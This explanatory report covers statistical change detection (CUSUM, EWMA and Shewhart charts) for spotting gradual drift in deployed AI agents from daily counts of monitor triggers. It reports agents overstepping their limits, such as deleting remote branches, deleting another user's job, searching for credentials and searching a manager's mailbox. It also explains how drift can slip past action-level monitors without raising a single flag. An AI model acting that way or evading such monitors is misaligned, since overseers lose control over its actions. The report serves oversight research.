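# Detecting gradual behavioural drift in deployed AI agents from minor policy triggers

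## What a stream of policy triggers measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a company's database, that carries out a task through a series of actions with little or no human input. Companies that deploy agents set policies on what the agents may do. Nobody can read every session, so the companies run monitors, which are automated checks that flag possible policy breaches in an agent's actions. A monitor can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model. A trigger is a flag for a possible minor breach. The daily count of triggers forms a time series, like daily counts of factory defects or hospital infections, and statisticians have worked for a century on methods for detecting changes in such series. It is a newer question whether these methods can detect a gradual worsening in an agent's behaviour from flags that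 would worry hardly anyone individually.

Testing before release cannot show whether a deployed agent's behaviour is drifting. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) says this is because controlled tests do not reproduce the variety of real use, and because an agent given the same task twice may do different things. The review, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published after three workshops and a survey of 87 papers, also reports that practitioners struggle to set a baseline (the rate to expect when nothing has changed) and to detect drift from it. Labels showing which sessions really went wrong often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

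Two monitors in current use show what a trigger looks like. The first is a classifier in Claude Code, a coding agent, that checks potentially harmful actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of what the classifier should block, adapted from an internal incident log. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another asked it to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another session, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

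The second monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the flag arrives. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that someone should review the agent's actions. It does not establish that the agent went against its instructions, and the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Organisations can have the alerts sent to their own server, as OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains, and so collect a stream of triggers. A trigger is confirmed once a human reviewer judges it to be a real breach. The raw count is available at the end of each day, but review takes time, so the confirmed count comes later, if at all.

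### Drift across sessions and failure within one

Behavioural drift is a lasting, gradual change in how often an agent breaches policy on the same kinds of task. An agent that breaches policy in 0.5% of its sessions every month has a fault but has not drifted. If that share gradually rises to 0.8% over a quarter on the same kinds of task, the agent has drifted, even if no single session looks worse than the earlier breaches.

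Much of the research on agents uses "drift" differently, to mean an agent going wrong during a single run. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study agents that exceed their authority because the extra access looks useful. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searches a manager's mailbox. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut, and the more capable models took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. These rates are high by design, because the team kept a task only if the agent took the shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. They describe the benchmark as a stress test that does not estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

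Other papers use wording even closer to this report's, but they describe failures within a single session. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), "behavioral drift" begins at the step after which a run no longer matches any faithful way of doing the task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), "goal drift" is a departure from the instructed goal over a long run. In the experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept to their goal under pressure but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. Monitors flag within-session failures, so all of these could feed a trigger stream, but none of the papers measures whether such failures become more common from one month to the next.

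*Agent Drift* (2026) studies change over many interactions, and its main result is that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That number comes from 847 simulated workflows, so it reflects the simulation's assumptions and does not measure drift in a deployed agent.

### The trigger-rate identity

The trigger rate is the share of sessions that raise a trigger. For one type of task it depends on three quantities. The breach rate *b* is the share of sessions with a real breach, the sensitivity *s* is the share of those that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of breach-free sessions that the monitor flags anyway. Every trigger comes either from a breach that the monitor caught or from a harmless session that it flagged by mistake, so the rate is *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Epidemiologists have long used this relation for imperfect medical tests, and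 *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' output. For an agent with several types of task, where type *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the work, the overall trigger rate is

$$r=\sum_k w_k\,\bigl[\,b_k s_k+(1-b_k)f_k\,\bigr].$$

Multiplying *r* by the number of sessions gives the expected count.

If an agent handles 2,000 sessions a day and has a breach rate of 0.5%, ten sessions a day contain a real breach. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.6% would flag eight of those ten and about 12 of the 1,990 harmless sessions. The count would therefore be about 20 triggers a day, or 1% of sessions. More than half of them would be mistakes, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless sessions far outnumber breaches.

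These values are invented, but published ones are not far off. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Both rates are per action, and a session contains many actions. If each checked action independently carried a 0.4% risk of a false flag, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that one team at the software company Gusto found a denial by the classifier in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The match with the calculated 10% is a coincidence, since nobody has published how long those sessions were or how many of the denials were correct. A per-session rate still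 depends on session length, because longer sessions give a per-action monitor more chances to err.

### Four reasons for a rise

Suppose the count in the example rises from 20 a day to 25. In the identity, this could come from a change in the agent's behaviour (*b*), in its workload (*w* and the number of sessions) or in the monitor (*s* and *f*). It could also be chance, because the identity gives only an average. The table shows how large each kind of systematic change would have to be to raise the average to about 25. The calculation for the mix of work assumes that routine tasks end in a breach 0.25% of the time and riskier tasks 2.75%.

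| What changes | Size of the change | Real breaches a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (20 triggers a day) | None | 10 |
| Behaviour | Breach rate on the same work goes from 0.5% to 0.82% | 16 |
| Workload: amount | Sessions go from 2,000 to 2,500 a day | 12 to 13 |
| Workload: mix | Riskier tasks go from 10% to 23% of sessions | 16 |
| Monitor | False-positive rate goes from 0.6% to 0.85% | 10 |

In the behaviour row, triggers have risen by only 25%, although breaches have risen by more than 60%. The total also includes about 12 false triggers, which haven't increased, so it rises by a smaller percentage than breaches do.

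A shift towards riskier tasks can produce as many real breaches as a change in the agent's behaviour, even if the agent handles any given task as it did before. Someone responsible for the damage has reason to care equally about both. But finding out whether the agent has changed requires comparing each day's trigger count with the count expected from that day's tasks.

An increase of a quarter of a percentage point in the monitor's false-positive rate is enough to produce the rise in the example, and a change in the monitor's design can move that rate much further. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions on its own, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% on the same traffic. Better sensitivity could not explain the rise by itself, since a monitor that caught all ten breaches would still produce only 22 triggers. A change in coverage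 can also affect the count. OpenAI's monitor covers requests through one of the company's programming interfaces but not another, so a customer who moved an agent to the covered interface could start to receive alerts even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

Changes can also cancel out. If the breach rate rose to 0.82% while the monitor's sensitivity fell from 80% to 49%, the count would stay at 20. The raw stream gives only the left side of the identity, and the right side has several unknowns for every type of task. Separating them requires information beyond the total, such as records of the workload or human review of a sample of sessions.

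### Chance and the single-day limit

When many independent sessions each carry the same small probability of a trigger, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution very closely. With an average of λ triggers a day, the probability of exactly *k* is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!},$$

and the standard deviation is the square root of λ. For an average of 20 that is about 4.5. On roughly two days in three the count lies between 16 and 24, and on about 16% of days it is 25 or more. A single day with 25 triggers is therefore something to expect about once a week from an agent that has not changed at all.

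Triggers in real streams can be correlated. If fifty sessions call the same faulty script, they may raise fifty triggers together. Trigger counts then vary more than they would if events were independent, which is called overdispersion, and limits based on the Poisson distribution are too tight.

The oldest control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Labs in the 1920s, raises an alarm when a single observation falls more than three standard deviations from the average. In the example the upper limit is 20 + 3 × 4.47, or about 33, so it takes 34 triggers in one day to raise an alarm. Three terms describe how well such a rule works:

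- A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed.
- The average run length is the mean time until an alarm. When nothing has changed, it is the mean time between false alarms.
- The detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm.

If triggers average a steady 20 a day, the probability of 34 or more on any given day is about 0.27%. An alarm set at 34 therefore has an average run length of about 370 days, or about one false alarm a year, which is manageable.

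An alarm limit of 34 triggers a day is slow to detect a small rise. If the average jumps overnight from 20 to 25, the chance of reaching 34 on any given day is still only 5%. The alarm then takes 20 days on average to go off, and about one time in five it doesn't go off for a whole month. Gradual drift is even harder to detect, because when the average has risen only to 22, the daily chance of an alarm is about 1%. Lowering the limit to 25 would catch the jump in about two days, but it would also cause about one false alarm a week.

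The rule's weakness is that it ignores every day but the latest. Over 30 days, an average of 20 triggers a day gives 600 triggers and an average of 25 gives 750. The standard deviation of the monthly total is about 24.5, so the two totals are about six standard deviations apart. CUSUM and EWMA charts work by accumulating this evidence, which is spread thinly over many days.

### Behaviour that triggers nothing

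Adding up triggers over time helps detect drift only if the drift changes the number of triggers. Suppose the agent starts committing a kind of breach that the monitor has no rule for, so the monitor flags these sessions no more often than harmless ones. Even with a hundred such breaches a day, the count in the example would stay at 20 triggers.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that a gap of this sort is unavoidable for a wide class of monitors. When someone first authorises an agent, a certain set of runs counts as acceptable. Whether a run belongs to that set can depend on the run as a whole, for instance on the proportion of its actions that only read data. The monitor, however, checks each action separately against fixed rules, an assumption Fernandez calls local observability. Suppose two runs consist entirely of permitted actions, but only one has an acceptable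 proportion of reading. The monitor flags neither, so any procedure that uses only the flag must treat them alike and misclassify one. The acceptable set is therefore not identifiable from the flag. An agent can also move from acceptable runs to unacceptable ones in small steps, each taking it further from its original behaviour, without setting off a single trigger.

The theorem's stated conditions are too weak for its conclusion. They require only that some runs be acceptable and some not, but if the acceptable runs were exactly those with no forbidden action, the flag would identify them perfectly. The argument holds where policy also limits whole runs in some way that the rules for single actions do not, which is plausible for many policies but is a further premise. Even then, it shows only that the flag cannot settle every case. The flag can still provide evidence, because an agent that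 moves towards riskier tools may well take forbidden actions more often too, which would raise the count. How closely silent change and triggers move together in practice has to be measured.

The paper's simulations cannot settle whether policy triggers reveal gradual drift. In the main example, an agent chooses among six tools for 300 steps. Its share of safe actions falls from 72% to 26%, and a measure of its distance from a frozen record of its early behaviour rises from 0.154 to 0.217, but there are no triggers. The setup ruled them out, because the two actions that the monitor forbade were not among the six tools. The only other rule capped the length of delegation chains (one agent passing work to another) at 10, and the simulated chains never went past 5. A later test on real agent software used a mock model that picked tools according to preset probabilities, again with no forbidden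 tool among its choices.

Fernandez also writes that every practical enforcement system known to the author judges actions one at a time, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) now presents a monitor for workflows whose steps add up to a forbidden result. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 38 of 40 violations that were local to one step. So monitors can narrow the gap, though cumulative violations remain harder to catch. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing limits on agents, recommends first that deployers not rely on action-level enforcement alone.

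A stream can also be empty because the detector does not respond to the breaches that occur. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, its automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, including errors in the cart and in order confirmation. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. A language model in the same system had detected many of the problems. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in a set of 220 conversations, but none reached the gate. The gate's count would have stayed at zero however many orders the agent got wrong, so no statistical correction could recover the breach rate from it.

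## The mathematics of CUSUM and EWMA charts

When real breaches raise the trigger count slightly, charts that accumulate evidence over many days can reveal the rise sooner than the single-day limit of 34. Ewan Page published the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954, and S. W. Roberts published the EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart in 1959. Both come from factory quality control. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes alarm rules of the same family for deployed language models.

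### Deriving the CUSUM chart

A CUSUM chart compares two explanations of the recent counts. In the running example, these are that triggers still average 20 a day and that the average rose to 25 on some earlier day. The derivation below follows *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), which obtains Page's CUSUM chart from the likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio for one day is the probability of that day's count if the average is 25, divided by its probability if the average is 20. For *x* triggers, the Poisson formula gives

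$$\frac{e^{-25}\,25^{x}/x!}{e^{-20}\,20^{x}/x!}=e^{-5}\,(1.25)^{x}.$$

Its logarithm is the day's score, *Z* = *x* ln 1.25 − 5. A day with 24 triggers scores 0.36, which is weak evidence for the higher average, and a day with 19 scores −0.76.

If the days are independent, their scores add up. With a known date for the suspected change, it would be enough to add the scores from that date onwards. The date is unknown, so the chart uses whichever starting day gives the largest total. Nobody has to check every starting day separately, because a simple recursion gives the same answer:

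$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+Z_n),\qquad W_0=0.$$

A negative total means the counts so far fit an average of 20 better than a rise to 25. Carrying that total forward would make a later rise harder to detect, so the sum restarts from zero.

Dividing everything by ln 1.25 turns the scores into numbers of triggers, which are easier to read:

$$C_n=\max(0,\;C_{n-1}+x_n-k),\qquad k=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0)}=\frac{5}{\ln 1.25}=22.41.$$

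Here μ₀ is the baseline average of 20 triggers a day, μ₁ is the raised average of 25, and *k* is the allowance. Each day the chart adds the number of triggers minus *k* to a running sum. While the true average is 20, the sum falls by 2.41 a day on average and stays close to zero. When the true average is 25, it rises by 2.59 a day on average.

### The threshold and a worked run

The chart alarms when the sum reaches a threshold. On the log-likelihood scale, a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ days when nothing has changed. For a run length of at least a year, the threshold is ln 365, or 5.9, and dividing by ln 1.25 converts it to 26.4 triggers.

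The guarantee comes from treating the chart as a series of simpler tests. Suppose a new test starts every day and adds up scores from that day on, without ever resetting. If the average is still 20, each test's expected likelihood ratio stays at 1, so the probability that the ratio ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. The CUSUM chart alarms as soon as any test's ratio reaches γ. Since only one new test starts each day, the mean wait for an alarm is at least γ days.

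Suppose the next nine days bring 24, 19, 27, 26, 22, 28, 25, 30 and 29 triggers.

| Day | Triggers | Triggers minus 22.41 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 19 | −3.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| 4 | 26 | 3.59 | 8.18 |
| 5 | 22 | −0.41 | 7.77 |
| 6 | 28 | 5.59 | 13.36 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.59 | 15.95 |
| 8 | 30 | 7.59 | 23.54 |
| 9 | 29 | 6.59 | 30.13 |

The sum passes 26.4 on day 9 and the chart alarms, although no single day came near 34. The sum was last at zero on day 2, so the change most likely started on day 3. Counting from day 1 or day 4 would give smaller totals, 28.3 and 25.5 respectively.

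The guaranteed year is a minimum, and a standard approximation puts this chart's average run length at roughly 2,300 days. The average is so much longer partly because the sum usually jumps some way past the threshold, and partly because tests started on neighbouring days share most of their data, so their successes tend to cluster. Lowering the threshold to about 18 would cut the average run length to about a year between false alarms, and the chart would then have alarmed on day 8.

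All these figures depend on the Poisson model. If the counts were overdispersed, the sum would reach the threshold by chance more often than the guarantee allows.

### The EWMA chart

An EWMA chart plots a running average that gives the latest count a weight of λ and the previous value of the average a weight of 1 − λ:

$$z_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1},\qquad z_0=\mu_0.$$

Substituting the formula into itself shows that a count from *j* days ago has a weight of λ(1 − λ)ʲ. With λ = 0.1, today's count has a weight of 10%, a count from a week ago 4.8% and one from 30 days ago 0.4%. Unlike the CUSUM chart, the EWMA chart does not reset.

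Averaging removes much of the daily noise. If the counts are independent with variance σ², the running average has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_t)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right].$$

The bracket approaches 1 as the chart runs. For Poisson counts σ² equals the mean, so in the example the long-run variance of the EWMA is 20 × 0.1/1.9, or 1.05. Its standard deviation is 1.026, compared with 4.47 for the daily counts. An upper limit three standard deviations above the baseline is 20 + 3 × 1.026 = 23.08.

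For the nine counts above, the running average is 20.40, 20.26, 20.93, 21.44, 21.50, 22.15, 22.43, 23.19 and 23.77. It passes the limit of 23.08 on day 8, a day before the CUSUM chart alarms. The exact variance for each day is smaller at the start, so using it would lower the day 8 limit to 22.78, but the alarm would still come on day 8.

The earlier alarm does not make EWMA the better chart, because the two charts have different false-alarm rates and tolerating more false alarms can make either one faster. By a rough calculation, this EWMA chart goes about 1,400 days between false alarms on the upper side, compared with 2,300 for the CUSUM chart. With the lower CUSUM threshold of 18, both would have alarmed on day 8. The nine counts are also only one random sequence, and a fair comparison needs the average delay over many.

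An EWMA chart and a single-observation chart can have different false alarm rates even when both have limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline. *Package 'spc'* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a program that computes average run lengths, reproduces published values for normally distributed data. With these limits, an EWMA chart with λ = 0.05 averages 1,379 observations between false alarms, compared with 370 for a single-observation chart. The EWMA's running average changes slowly, so successive values are nearly the same and it has fewer separate opportunities to cross a limit.

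Poisson counts need a further adjustment, because high counts are more likely than a normal distribution implies. For a baseline of exactly 20 and λ = 0.27, one design in Knoth's manual sets the lower limit 3.09 standard deviations below the baseline and the upper limit 3.49 above it, which gives an average run length of 1,233. With these unequal limits, any lasting change in the average, up or down, shortens the expected wait for an alarm, whereas with equal limits a small range of changes would lengthen it.

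### Choosing the allowance and λ

The allowance determines what size of rise a CUSUM chart is most sensitive to. For normally distributed data, the best choice is halfway between the baseline and the raised average, as the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explain. The Poisson value of 22.41 is slightly below the halfway point of 22.5 because counts vary more when their average is higher.

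With the same one-year guarantee, a chart tuned to a rise from 20 to 22 would have an allowance of 20.98 and a threshold of 61.9. A chart tuned to a rise from 20 to 30 would have an allowance of 24.66 and a threshold of 14.6. Neither chart alarms by day 9 on the nine counts above. The first has reached only 41.2, because it is designed to accumulate a little evidence each day over many days. The second has reached 14.4, just short of its threshold, because days with 25 or 26 triggers add almost nothing to its sum.

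The allowance also affects which rises can go undetected for a long time. If the average settles at 22 and the allowance is 22.41, the sum still falls by 0.41 a day on average, so the chart will alarm only when a run of high counts eventually occurs. Detecting a rise of two triggers a day sooner requires a lower allowance, which means a longer wait when the rise is larger.

In an EWMA chart, λ has a similar role. At λ = 1 the running average is just the latest count, so the chart becomes a single-day chart. With smaller values, the chart averages over a longer period, so it detects smaller changes but responds more slowly to large ones. Textbooks commonly recommend values between about 0.05 and 0.25.

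A small λ has another drawback, which statisticians call inertia. Suppose a quiet period has lowered the agent's running average to 15. If the daily average then jumps to 25, the expected value of *z* takes about 16 days to reach 23.08, compared with nine days from a starting point of 20. A CUSUM chart avoids this problem because its sum cannot fall below zero. Starting from zero, the sum's expected path reaches 26.4 about ten days after the same jump. An EWMA chart used only to detect rises can include a similar floor, which stops the running average from falling far below the baseline.

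### Falls in the count, and very rare triggers

A fall in the trigger count can matter as much as a rise, since it may mean that the monitor has started to miss breaches. An EWMA chart covers falls with a lower limit. A CUSUM chart needs a second sum, which adds up shortfalls:

$$D_n=\max(0,\;D_{n-1}+k'-x_n).$$

For a fall from 20 to 16 triggers a day, the allowance *k*′ is 4/ln 1.25, or 17.93. Running both sums roughly adds their false-alarm rates, so if each gives one false alarm every two years, the pair gives about one a year.

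Some triggers are too rare for daily counts to be useful. The same likelihood ratio then works for each session separately, with two possible outcomes instead of a count. If *p*₀ is the baseline trigger rate and *p*₁ the raised rate, the score for a session is

$$Z=\begin{cases}\ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{if it raises a trigger,}\\[2pt] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

This is the Bernoulli CUSUM chart. For a rise from 1% to 1.25%, it is almost the same as the daily chart. Its allowance is 0.0112 triggers per session, or 22.41 over 2,000 sessions. The daily allowance grows with the number of sessions, so a day with 2,500 sessions has an allowance of 28.0. The chart does not adjust to a change in the kinds of task. That requires risk adjustment.

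If a kind of trigger appears in one session in 10,000, or about once every five days, and its rate doubles, each trigger adds 0.69 to the sum and each session without one subtracts 0.0001, so a day with no triggers subtracts 0.2. After the doubling, the sum grows by only 0.08 a day on average. It takes about 11 weeks to reach 5.9 because the sessions contain very little information about the change, even though the chart uses all of it.

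The guarantee is also less helpful at this scale. Its time is now measured in sessions, so a guaranteed year requires a threshold of ln 730,000, or 13.5. That threshold is far higher than necessary when each session contributes so little, so computing the average run length numerically is better. In Knoth's example, the baseline is 0.52 events a day, and a CUSUM chart with a false alarm every 500 days and a mean delay of seven days has to be tuned to an average of 1.56, three times the baseline. At 20 triggers a day, a 25% rise can be detected with a similar delay.

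### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

The likelihood ratio makes the CUSUM chart a sensible rule, but the derivation does not prove that it is the fastest. Speed is also hard to define, because the detection delay depends on when the change occurs and on the counts just before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that no rule has the smallest mean delay for every date of change.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged rules by their worst case. If ν is the last day before the change and *T* is the day of the alarm, the worst-case mean delay is

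$$D(T)=\sup_{\nu}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;E_\nu\!\left[(T-\nu)^{+}\mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\right].$$

The expression inside is the mean delay given the counts up to day ν. The measure takes the longest such delay over all histories of counts (the "ess sup" ignores histories with zero probability), and then over all dates. For a CUSUM chart, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero. The chart also starts at zero, so its worst-case delay equals its mean time to an alarm when the change is present from the first day, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains.

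Lorden considered every rule with an average run length of at least γ when there is no change. He proved that the smallest achievable worst-case delay grows like (ln γ)/*I* as γ tends to infinity, and that the CUSUM chart attains this rate. Here *I* is the Kullback–Leibler information, the average score per day after the change. In the example it is 25 ln 1.25 − 5 = 0.58, so (ln 365)/*I* is about ten days. Because the theorem is asymptotic, it shows that the ratio between the CUSUM delay and the best possible delay tends to 1 as false alarms become very rare, but not how close the ratio is to 1 at any particular γ.

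Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, closed that gap. For every γ of at least 1, a CUSUM chart whose threshold gives an average run length of exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule in Lorden's class. For counts, moving the threshold changes the average run length in jumps, so reaching exactly γ may require a random choice when the sum lands on the threshold. Knoth's program has an option for this.

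Both theorems assume that the observations are independent and come from one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. They also require the chart to use the exact likelihood ratio of the two distributions. In the example, the chart with an allowance of 22.41 is optimal for a sudden, permanent jump from 20 to 25 in the mean of independent Poisson counts, but not for a jump to 23 or 30. When the mean rises gradually, there is no single distribution after the change, so the theorems do not apply.

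Later work relaxes some of these conditions but usually loses exact optimality. Lorden's paper also covered a change of unknown size for a family of distributions that includes the Poisson. The rule for this case uses the most likely size and date of the change, and is only asymptotically optimal. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Tze Leung Lai extended this asymptotic optimality to the CUSUM chart for dependent observations in 1998. The chart then requires the distribution of each observation given all the earlier ones, both before and after the change, so triggers that come in clumps require a correct model of the clumping.

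*Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) replaces the exact log-likelihood ratio with an approximation and bounds the extra delay this causes, again for independent observations. It does not claim that the resulting rule is optimal.

The theorems are good reason to treat CUSUM as the standard for sudden changes, but they rely on the worst-case criterion and do not make it best by every reasonable measure. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a milder criterion, proposed by Moshe Pollak, that keeps the least favourable change date but averages over the histories of counts before it. A different chart, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, is asymptotically optimal under that criterion.

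In practice, the assumption of a known baseline is often the first to fail. Knoth's manual includes a calculation for an EWMA chart designed to have an average run length of 200. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from 20 earlier samples of five measurements each reduces the average run length to 144 and the median from 140 to 73, so half of all such charts give a false alarm within 73 observations. An agent's baseline also comes from a limited period of past counts, and if the estimate is too low by chance, every later day looks slightly worse than it was.

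### How the charts compare on a sudden step

Published comparisons usually assume normally distributed data and express the size of a change as a multiple of the standard deviation of a single observation. In the example, one standard deviation is 4.47 triggers, so the jump from 20 to 25 is 1.12 standard deviations. The normal distribution approximates the counts fairly well when the average is 20, but less well when triggers are rare.

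The next table gives the mean number of observations between a step change and the alarm. All four charts detect changes in both directions and average 500 observations between false alarms. The EWMA figures are from a 1990 paper by James Lucas and Michael Saccucci, as Knoth reproduces them. The single-observation figures follow directly from the normal distribution, and the figures for CUSUM, tuned to a step of 1, come from a standard approximation.

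| Step (standard deviations) | Approximate rise from 20 | Single observation | EWMA, λ = 0.5 | EWMA, λ = 0.03 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | to 21.1 | 374 | 255 | 76.7 | 145 |
| 0.5 | to 22.2 | 201 | 88.8 | 29.3 | 39 |
| 1 | to 24.5 | 55 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | to 26.7 | 18 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | to 28.9 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The charts that accumulate evidence detect small steps several times faster than the single-observation chart. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) also notes that the single-observation chart is insensitive to small shifts. CUSUM is the fastest chart in the table at a step of 1, the step its allowance is tuned for. The EWMA chart with λ = 0.03 is ahead at the two smallest steps and falls behind at the largest. A CUSUM chart with a lower allowance would also do better on small steps, so the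 table mostly shows the effect of tuning and is not evidence that one type of chart beats the other on small changes.

In the running example, the CUSUM chart with the threshold of about 18 gives roughly one false alarm a year and takes seven or eight days on average to detect an overnight jump to 25. The single-day limit of 34 has almost the same false-alarm rate but takes 20 days on average.

### How they compare on a slow rise

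Comparisons in which the average rises steadily are closer to the problem of gradual behavioural drift. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) reports average run lengths for an average that rises by the same amount at every observation. The table gives some of these results, as reproduced by Knoth. Every chart has 465 observations between false alarms on average. The chart in the fourth column also alarms when four out of five successive observations lie beyond a narrower limit, a common way to make a single-observation chart more sensitive.

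| Rise per day (standard deviations) | Days to go from 20 to 25 | Single observation | With four-of-five rule | EWMA, λ = 0.5 | EWMA, λ = 0.133 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 199 | 136.7 | 105.3 | 102.7 | 77.0 |
| 0.010 | 112 | 96.0 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.032 | 35 | 44.2 | 34.0 | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 13.1 |
| 0.32 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

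Charts that accumulate evidence also detect gradual change sooner than a single-observation chart, though their advantage is smaller than for a small lasting step. At a rise of 0.01 standard deviations a day, which would take the example's average from 20 to 25 in 16 weeks, the EWMA chart with the longer memory alarms after 54 days, when the average has reached about 22.4. The single-observation chart alarms after 96 days, when the average has reached about 24.3. The longer memory stops helping only when the average rises by one standard deviation a day, which is practically a jump.

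The choice between EWMA and CUSUM matters much less. In a 2009 comparison, also in Knoth's manual, Zou, Liu and Wang set three charts of each kind to an average run length of about 1,730 and looked only for rises. The table gives the CUSUM allowances in standard deviations above the baseline, so 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to about 21.1, 22.2 and 23.4 triggers in the example.

| Rise per day | CUSUM, 0.25 | CUSUM, 0.5 | CUSUM, 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.111 | EWMA, λ = 0.231 |
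|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 317 | 377 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.005 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 112 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.05 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.60 | 5.54 | 5.17 | 6.65 | 5.56 | 5.09 |

For slow rises, the best EWMA chart slightly outperforms the best CUSUM chart, by 8% at the slowest rate and 2% at a rate of 0.01. At faster rates, the two perform almost equally. These results do not contradict Moustakides's theorem, which covers only sudden changes. The tables do not compare CUSUM directly with single-observation charts, but since CUSUM performs nearly as well as EWMA, it should also beat the single-observation chart on slow drift.

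These delays assume that the drift begins when the chart starts, with the running average at the baseline. This could make EWMA look faster than it is, since inertia has had no chance to build up. On average the effect seems to be negligible. Knoth reports a simulation of one EWMA chart with a rise of 0.1 a day, in which the mean delay was 12.99 observations when the drift began immediately and 12.78 when it began at the 51st observation. Detection would still take longer if readings happened to run low just before the drift.

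How either chart is set matters more than which one is used. At a rise of 0.01 a day, changing the CUSUM allowance from 0.25 to 0.75 delays detection by 12 days, while switching from the best CUSUM chart to the best EWMA chart saves about one day. A high allowance slows detection because the sum does not tend to grow until the average has passed the allowance. In the running example, an average climbing from 20 at this rate would take 54 days to reach the allowance of 22.41. Someone expecting slow drift should therefore set the allowance well below the midpoint between the baseline and the level they fear, or choose a small λ.

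## False alarms against detection delay

Lowering a chart's threshold makes every alarm come sooner, including the false ones. Lorden's limit on how quickly any chart can detect a change gives a short formula for the delay an operator must accept at a given number of false alarms.

### The delay law

The formula depends on how much evidence one day's count supplies on average after a change. This is the Kullback–Leibler information in Lorden's theorem, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of counts before and after the change, it is

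$$D=\sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For Poisson counts with averages μ₀ and μ₁ it equals μ₁ ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀). As Itkin explains in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the law to a monitor of language-model output, a chart that gives one false alarm every γ days has to collect about ln γ of evidence before it alarms. Since each day supplies *D* on average,

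$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

The table applies this law to sudden, lasting jumps. The last two columns give the mean detection delay of a CUSUM chart tuned to each jump, calculated with a standard approximation.

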